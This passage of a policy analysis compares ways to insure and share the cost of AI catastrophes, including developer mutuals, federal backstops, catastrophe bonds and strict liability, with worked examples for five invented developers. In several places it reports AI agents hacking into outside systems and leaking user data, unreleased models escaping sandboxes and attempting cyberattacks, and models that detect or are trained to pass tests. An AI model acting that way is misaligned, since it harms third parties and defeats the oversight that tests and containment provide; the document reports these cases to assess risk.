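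Nobody sells such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, but would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers charges the average one-reactor site about 0.2 percent, so AI developers would pay roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of cover.

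Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear plant owners did. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover together, probably at a higher price. A shorter article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), says that members would pay premiums based on their risk profiles and activity levels. A safer developer would pay less, provided the mutual could tell that it was safer. Trout now works for a company that provides AI insurance, although the research predates the job.

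If the mutual needed more money after a disaster, it could copy Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges members extra in proportion to their premiums. A developer that had earned a lower premium would then also owe less for another member's disaster. Trout doesn't discuss this, but it would matter a great deal in a small mutual. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at an annual premium of 10 percent, they would pay $1 billion a year in total, so a single full claim would use up two years of premiums.

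Trout criticizes funds that charge everyone a flat rate, such as the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Such a fund can pay victims, but it gives a company no reason to prevent spills, so Trout considers it reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Defenders of equal nuclear charges rely on the same condition.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a mutual, as Trout had earlier. Its 37 listed contributors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed doesn't mean that a contributor or their employer endorses every claim. The paper also supports a version of Friedman's rule, in which the rest of the industry would pay what a bankrupt developer couldn't. It argues that developers already share a reputation,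 which one bad accident could ruin for all of them, and that shared liability would turn this common interest into a definite financial one.

Trout and colleagues don't say how the developers would divide that liability. They leave a full treatment of insurance for catastrophes to a future paper, and they say the proportions in their diagram of the layers are illustrative.

### Government money behind the industry

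A CSIS report recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. Private insurance would pay first, then the industry through charges collected after the event, and finally the government. The report cites Trout and colleagues' figures of roughly $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions of dollars for the second. It does not say how developers would divide the cost of the second layer, or whether a safer developer would pay less.

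The proposal is more detailed about what should trigger payment. Congress would define the kind of model failure covered, set a minimum total loss and name an official to certify that the event qualified. Vague wording can cause years of litigation. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that similar disputes could arise over what counts as an insurable AI incident.

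CSIS and Trout et al. both describe the government as the final layer under Price-Anderson. For large reactors, that overstates the law, which specifies no source of money beyond the industry's two layers. If Congress copied the statute's wording for AI, insurers and victims wouldn't know whether the government would pay.

Another of Trout's proposals, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would have the government insure the risks that nobody else can. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. Trout would spend the fees on programs such as safety research instead of saving them for claims, so taxpayers would presumably pay for an actual disaster.

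To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, probably once a year. It would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose respondents expect 10 percent of the others to put the yearly chance of some disaster above 1 in 1,000, but 20 percent do. Everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same.

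Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout designed the fee partly in response to the nuclear indemnity fee, which depends only on a reactor's power and so can encourage operators to build smaller reactors but not to run them more safely. The AI fee could have a similar weakness. In Trout's sample survey question, respondents estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If every question took that form, two developers using the same amount would pay the same fee, however careful each was. To reward care, the survey would have to have respondents assess each developer separately.

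Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) also proposes a program similar to Price-Anderson. The article's examples are medical risk tools and self-driving vehicles, so it deals with more ordinary harms than the other proposals. Its abstract mentions a pricing model but not how participants would divide the cost.

### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put cash into a fund and receive high yearly payments from the developers. If a defined AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

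Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score in an independent safety index. No other proposal links cost to safety as clearly, but the index doesn't exist yet. Reti and Weil think organizations that already test AI models could supply what the index needs.

They assume that the fund would lose 2 percent of its money in an average year and that investors would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

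yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million would cover only 0.4 percent of the damage from a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. Reti and Weil expect the market could grow to several billion dollars within years.

The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event or the industry's total losses. Reti and Weil warn that using total losses could weaken each developer's incentive, because all of them would share the cost of one developer's failure. They hope the safety surcharge would make up for some of this.

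### Strict liability without a pool

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of powerful AI, has proposed a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers liable without creating a pool. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would cover developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if a model they controlled caused a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

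If one developer built a model and another added new abilities to it, a victim could collect the full damages from either. The developer that paid could then recover part of that amount from the other, based on how much each had contributed to the harm. A competitor that had not worked on the model would owe nothing.

This rule gives a developer a stronger reason than equal shares would to make its own models safe, but no reason to worry about the safety of an unrelated competitor's models. The bill doesn't cap liability, but it doesn't require insurance either, and a developer can't pay more than it has. If one developer alone caused $100 billion of damage and had $30 billion, victims would be $70 billion short.

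The bill might even interfere with insurance. It would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for this liability. Read literally, that could include an insurance policy, because the insurer agrees to indemnify the developer. The Future of Life Institute probably didn't intend this. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), presents the clause as protection for smaller companies whose contracts make them take on a developer's liability. A legislature could solve the problem by exempting insurance.

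According to an abstract on LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects more broadly to strict liability for AI because many victims already have health or other insurance. Making companies insure the same injuries would partly duplicate that cover, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. His argument is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, because many losses in a catastrophe could exceed the victims' own cover.

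### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Pricing by risk works only if someone can tell a careful developer from a careless one. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can do this well enough to make developers safer. They point to cyber insurance, where fast-changing technology made it hard for insurers to judge how well their customers were protected. Some insurers also found it easier to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. After an attack, they sometimes brought in lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

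Trout accepts much of this. An insurer that can't judge a developer's precautions may have to set premiums by size and type of business. Such premiums would still discourage a developer from releasing products too widely or too quickly, but they wouldn't reward it for making those products safer. An insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain safeguards, as cyber insurers now do with customers without extra login checks.

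Some evidence suggests that insurance works better for catastrophes than for small losses. In the pollution insurance research Trout reviews, companies with cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes became less careful, while cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents. This supports a narrow insurance requirement over a broad one. But storage tanks change slowly and inspectors know what to look for, neither of which is true of frontier AI.

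Trout also cites nuclear insurers' estimate, from the 1970s or earlier, that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be much closer to the actual rate than a government estimate of once in 20,000. But insurers did badly with risks they hadn't thought about, such as the September 11 attacks and business closures during the pandemic. An AI catastrophe could be a risk that insurers estimate well or one they haven't thought about.

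Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a tax on AI risk would be impractical because nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability because courts can assess the harm after it happens. They also point out that a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Strict liability could therefore help an insurance scheme, and would leave insurers less to gain from hiding evidence of negligence.

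Their objection to measurement weakens the case for Trout's government fee more than the case for a shared pool, because a pool requires only an estimate of how members' risks compare. Even that comparison could be hard to defend when billions of dollars depend on it.

Licensed auditors might provide the comparison. A bipartisan House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would make large frontier developers hire one every six months, according to CSIS. Weil has warned that developers would look for lenient auditors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS, whose report had funding from the group that developed the auditor model, replies that the government would license these auditors. Using audits to set shares of a multibillion-dollar bill would give developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

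The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that special measures are needed. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may be right about ordinary claims, but specialist policies are limited to $50 million, so the market is still far from able to cover a catastrophe.

### How each proposal divides the cost

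| Proposal | Who pays | How they divide the cost | Does safety change a developer's share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The developer at fault, then all other frontier developers | By riskiness, estimated from computing power, parameters and AI revenue | Only if the formula also measures safety |
| Developers' mutual | Members, through premiums | By risk profile and activity level | Yes, if the mutual can measure it |
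| Government indemnity | Developers pay fees in advance; the government pays claims | By computing power and surveyed risk | Only if the survey rates each developer |
| Staged federal backstop | Private insurers, then the industry, then the government | Not specified | Not specified |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments from developers | Base rate plus a surcharge from a safety index | Yes |
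| Model strict-liability bill | Developers that worked on the model | By contribution to the harm | Not directly, but a safer model is less likely to cause harm |

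## Equal shares tested on five unequal AI developers

This example uses invented figures to show how an equal split would affect a small group of developers with very different risks. Suppose five companies, A to E, make up the whole pool, and each has its own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Every catastrophe costs the pool $20 billion, and all five companies share the bill, including the one responsible.

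| Developer | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected yearly charge, equal shares | Expected yearly charge, by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $80 million | $20 million |
| B | 0.1% | $80 million | $20 million |
| C | 0.2% | $80 million | $40 million |
| D | 0.4% | $80 million | $80 million |
| E | 1.2% | $80 million | $240 million |

Together the five have about a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, so the pool's expected cost is $400 million a year. Under equal shares, A and B each pay $60 million a year more than their own risk justifies, and C pays $40 million more. These overpayments total $160 million, which is the amount E underpays. D has exactly the average risk, so it neither gains nor loses.

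If E halved its risk, the pool would save $120 million a year. E would keep a fifth of that, or $24 million, under equal shares and all of it under accurate risk shares. If the safety work cost $50 million a year, E would lose $26 million a year under equal shares and gain $70 million under risk shares.

In a pool of 95 equal members, E would keep only about $1.3 million of the saving, so a small pool gives each member a much stronger incentive than the nuclear pool does. But a small pool also makes each safe company pay more for a dangerous one. Each of the other four developers pays $48 million a year toward the catastrophes E is expected to cause, compared with about $2.5 million in a pool of 95.

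### When the riskiest developer can't pay

Suppose also that the five companies earn $100 billion a year between them, and that the riskiest is the smallest. A small developer might well spend less on safety while it tries to catch up, although the real pattern could be the reverse, since the largest developers may run the most capable models for the most people. After one catastrophe, the members would owe:

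| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| B | $40 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| C | $15 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| D | $4 billion | $4 billion | $800 million | $4 billion |
| E | $1 billion | $4 billion | $200 million | $12 billion |

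If the pool charged by revenue, E could probably pay its bill. But its expected charge would be only $4 million a year, a sixtieth of what its risk justifies, and halving that risk would save it just $1.2 million.

Under equal shares, E would owe four years' revenue, while A would owe about five weeks'. Suppose E could raise only $1 billion by selling everything it had, leaving $3 billion of its share unpaid. If each member owed only its own share and nobody guaranteed the shortfall, victims would get $17 billion of their $20 billion. If the pool's rules made the other developers cover defaults, each would owe $4.75 billion instead of $4 billion. If the government advanced the $3 billion and couldn't recover it, taxpayers would bear the loss, as they could in the nuclear pool.

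Charging each developer according to its actual risk would make the default larger. E would owe $12 billion and leave $11 billion unpaid. If the other four covered that in proportion to their risk, D's bill would rise from $4 billion to $9.5 billion, more than twice its yearly revenue, and D might default too.

The prospect of default also removes most of E's incentive to reduce its risk. E can pay at most $1 billion whether the shares are equal or risk-based, so halving its risk lowers its expected payments by only $6 million a year. A risk-based charge that falls due after a disaster motivates only companies that could pay it. A premium charged in advance would avoid this problem, because E would pay while it was still in business. But at $240 million a year, the premium would take about a quarter of E's revenue, and E might sell itself or close. That could be the right outcome for a company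 whose expected damage is so large compared with its income.

### Whether developers are alike and easy to count

An equal split suits reactors partly because they are similar machines. The largest operating in the United States has less than three times the capacity of the smallest. AI companies vary much more. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that six of them signed a safety accord with President Trump in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising.

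Their safety records probably differ too. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that provides AI infrastructure. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also broken into a nonpublic Australian government health portal and leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. These incidents don't prove that OpenAI is the riskiest of these developers, because the others may have found or disclosed less. But a chip company that also trains models probably doesn't pose the same risk as OpenAI.

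Congress could divide the cost of a nuclear accident by counting reactors, because each one is a physical plant with a license. AI has no equally obvious unit. If a pool counted companies, a merger would change what every company owed. If A and B merged, the new company would owe $5 billion after a catastrophe instead of the $8 billion they would have owed separately, while C, D and E would each owe $5 billion instead of $4 billion.

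Counting models would favor a company that released one large model over a company that released several small ones. It would also ignore how much people used each model, although one model can run as thousands of agents at once. A threshold based on computing power would give developers a reason to stop just below it, much as the 100 MWe threshold does for reactor designers.

Revenue is easier to measure, but a pool would have to decide which revenue to count. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $350 billion for 2024, mostly from advertising. Basing Google's charge on all of that would make little sense, but basing it only on sales of AI products would miss the AI inside its search engine. The pool would also need a rule for counting sales through other companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer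 might report either $100 or $80 in revenue.

### What federal regulators can do

The NRC can require a reactor's licensee to prove each year that it could pay its share, and can revoke the license if it doesn't pay. A pool of AI developers would need an authority with similar powers, and federal law doesn't yet provide for one.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a review system that could give national security agencies access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities for 30 days before release. The system is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The September accord, which Trump called "morally binding," is also voluntary. In it, the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to test them, and a board committee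 to review the results.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees these promises. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the deadlines the six companies agreed to in December. By December 31 each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies hold no licenses that could be revoked if they broke their promises.

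Congress is considering three stronger bills, none of which it had enacted by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test the models | What is distinctive about it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
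| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would be the most useful for collecting a shared charge. If Congress allowed it, a regulator that approves releases could refuse approval to any developer that couldn't show it was able to pay. Hashim and colleagues think the administration already uses something like this approval system in practice, but a pool that might have to collect billions of dollars would need a firmer legal basis.

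The SAFE AI Act would be better for setting risk-based shares, because evaluators working inside a company should learn more about its safety than outsiders can. Its liability rule would also matter because, as Friedman points out, making developers cover one another's unpaid damages has little effect if courts rarely find a developer liable. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until the middle of 2028.

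Regulators need to consider more than a developer's size. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have varied oversight with size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the invented pool, that would probably mean the lightest oversight for E, the riskiest member.

### Who stays in, who can pay and who fails together

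A reactor usually operates for decades and can't leave the secondary layer without the NRC's permission. AI developers merge, move and go out of business much more easily. If the invented pool were as voluntary as the White House accord, A and B would each save $60 million a year by leaving and paying for their own risks. The other three would then each owe an expected $120 million a year. C, whose own risk costs $40 million a year, would want to leave next.

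Congress could make membership compulsory for American developers, but it would struggle to collect from a foreign one. If E were a Chinese company outside the pool, the other four developers' expected charges would fall from $80 million to $40 million each, but no pool would pay people harmed by E's models. If membership made American models more expensive, some customers might switch to E's.

Open-weight models create a harder problem because anyone can download and change them, and the developer can't recall the copies. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, controls who runs its reactor. Suppose C released an open-weight model and a stranger removed its safeguards and used it in an attack. If the pool paid, its members would be insuring the behavior of people they can't control. If it didn't, victims would get nothing from the pool even though a member had built the model.

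Some developers could easily pay a large charge. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so a $4 billion charge would take about two weeks' profit. Others depend on investors, who might stop providing money after a catastrophe. Trout describes a young industry with many venture-backed startups, and the weaker companies could be billed just as they lost customers and funding. Reactor owners could face a similar problem, but a utility can often still sell electricity from other plants.

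An equal split is also easier to afford if catastrophes are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely. In the invented pool, the chance of two or more in the same year would then be about 1 in 8,500. But developers use similar training methods and often the same chips and cloud companies, so one flaw or new attack method could affect several of them. If all five had a catastrophe at once, each would owe $20 billion, compared with $4 billion for a single catastrophe.

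LawAI writes that in 2026 unreleased models at frontier companies broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attempted cyberattacks. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups described a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". Similar failures at about the same time give some reason to worry that the companies share a weakness, but they could also mean that developers looked harder for such incidents after the first one became public.

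### What developers would gain by watching one another

Despite these differences, equal shares have some advantages for AI. Congress could write the rule in a sentence, and every developer could work out its bill without a lawyer or a risk model. Nobody would have to defend a safety score in court. If agents from several companies contributed to the same disaster, the pool could also divide the cost without first deciding how much each had contributed.

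The best argument is that developers in a small pool would have strong reasons to press one another to be safer. The table shows who would benefit each year if E halved its risk, assuming that every member could pay:

| Rule | Saving to E | Saving to A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 5 members | $24 million | $24 million |
| Equal shares, 95 members | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Shares by revenue, 5 members | $1.2 million | $48 million |
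| Shares by risk, 5 members | $120 million | $0 |

Accurate risk shares give E the strongest reason to make itself safer, but give A no financial reason to help. Equal shares give A and E the same financial reason to make E safer. Revenue shares rely almost entirely on the large companies to make the small one safer, which could work if they have better safety teams and some way to influence E.

Developers would also have a reason to share safety tools. Friedman explains that a good tool for controlling AI behavior is hard to profit from, because others can easily copy it once its owner releases it. Suppose A invents one that would halve any developer's risk. Under equal shares, A's expected charge would fall by $2 million a year if A kept the tool private, and by $40 million a year if A gave it to everyone.

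Competition could easily outweigh that gain. When operators founded INPO, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers. If sharing the tool helped rivals take even 1 percent of A's sales, A would lose $400 million in revenue, ten times what it saved on the pool. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he had been "dragging" his feet on AI and humanoid robots, but sped up after deciding that others would build them anyway. A shared bill would give developers some reason to slow down together, but they would do so only if that reason outweighed the rewards for getting ahead.

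Friedman argues that if the pool made some developers more reckless, the others would have even more reason to restrain them. The others would have that incentive, but they would also need a legal way to act on it.

Antitrust law may be an obstacle to such an arrangement. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs want three times their damages and a court order.

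AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," or an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His view carries more weight because he also helps lead the White House AI task force, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose a structure for safety talks.

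A pool might not need such a broad exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies on what companies may do. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that existing law already leaves developers more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

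That may be right about sharing research or agreeing to outside audits, but it is less reassuring about stopping a dangerous company, the most useful thing a monitor could do. INPO's worst rating meant a plant had to shut down. If A, B, C and D told E to withhold its next model, four competitors would be agreeing to keep a rival's product off the market. They might face a lawsuit even if they were right about the danger. It would be safer for them to report their concerns to a regulator with the power to block the release.

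Secrecy is another obstacle, because a developer can't tell whether a rival is dangerous without seeing what happens inside it. In the September letter, ARI and the other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or decide who is liable for harm.

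INPO dealt with a similar problem by borrowing inspectors from other utilities, but an engineer on loan from a competing AI developer could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. A pool could instead use independent inspectors and give members only the ratings. The auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire might eventually do this work. To discourage leniency, the pool could choose the auditors rather than let each company pick its own.

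### Adding a safety surcharge to a revenue share

A compromise would be to divide the bill by revenue and charge more to developers with poor safety ratings. If r is a developer's revenue and s is its safety multiplier, its share would be:

share of developer i = (r_i × s_i) / (r_A × s_A + r_B × s_B + … + r_E × s_E)

Suppose E gets a multiplier of 3 and everyone else gets 1. E's share rises from 1 percent to about 2.9 percent, so it owes $588 million after a catastrophe, which it might be able to pay. Its expected charge is still about $12 million a year, compared with the $240 million that would match its risk. If E halved its risk and returned to a multiplier of 1, it would save about $9 million a year, compared with $1.2 million without the multiplier. The pool would save $120 million.

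A larger multiplier wouldn't solve the problem, because E would need one of almost 150 to owe 60 percent of the bill, and it couldn't pay that much. When the riskiest company is also the smallest, no way of dividing a bill after a disaster can give it a share that both reflects its risk and is small enough for it to pay.

Charging the safety surcharge in advance works better. The pool could divide catastrophe bills by revenue but also collect $60 million a year from any developer with a poor rating, which would be 6 percent of E's revenue. If halving its risk earned E a good rating, E would save about $61 million a year in total, roughly half of the pool's saving. The pool could put the surcharges in a fund for victims, which would reduce everyone's bill after a catastrophe.

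Friedman suggests another version, modeled on the mutual insurers that many large American law firms own together. Developers that met minimum safety standards would get basic cover, and could get more by adopting further safety practices. The insurer would only have to check whether a developer followed the required practices, rather than work out how much more dangerous one developer is than another.

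### How accurate a safety score would have to be

Dividing costs by safety score could work better than dividing them equally, even if the scores were quite inaccurate. Suppose evaluators put E's yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.6 percent when it is really 1.2 percent, but get the other developers right. E would pay 43 percent of the costs instead of the correct 60 percent, but equal shares would charge it only 20 percent. Evaluators would have to underestimate E's risk sixfold before its share fell that low.

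Overestimating risk could be unfair to a safe company. If evaluators overestimated A's risk nearly fivefold, A would pay as much as it does under equal shares, and with a larger error it would pay more. D would have the strongest complaint, because an equal share matches its risk exactly and any error in its score would move its charge away from the right amount.

Experts disagree widely about the overall danger of AI. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 percent. This disagreement matters more for setting a surcharge in advance than for dividing a bill, because the surcharge's dollar amount depends on the overall risk, while a bill can be divided just by comparing the members with one another.

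Comparing developers is still difficult. No AI catastrophe has happened that would let evaluators check their scores against real losses. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The models in the 2026 incidents that LawAI described were unreleased, so testing only before public release could have come too late to reveal the danger. The SAFE AI Act would address that last problem by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

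A high-stakes score would also give developers a reason to improve the score without becoming safer. If E trained its models to do well on the pool's tests and so halved its estimated risk, its expected charge under risk shares would fall by about $69 million a year. The other four would pay that amount instead, and the chance of a catastrophe would stay the same. Charging developers for every incident they reported would give them a reason to report fewer.

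For now, a modest surcharge for missing safeguards would be easier to defend than a detailed risk score. An auditor can check whether a company monitors its agents, tests models before using them internally and reports incidents on time, but would find it much harder to check whether those safeguards would stop a serious failure. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, had only green ratings while its reactor head was corroding.
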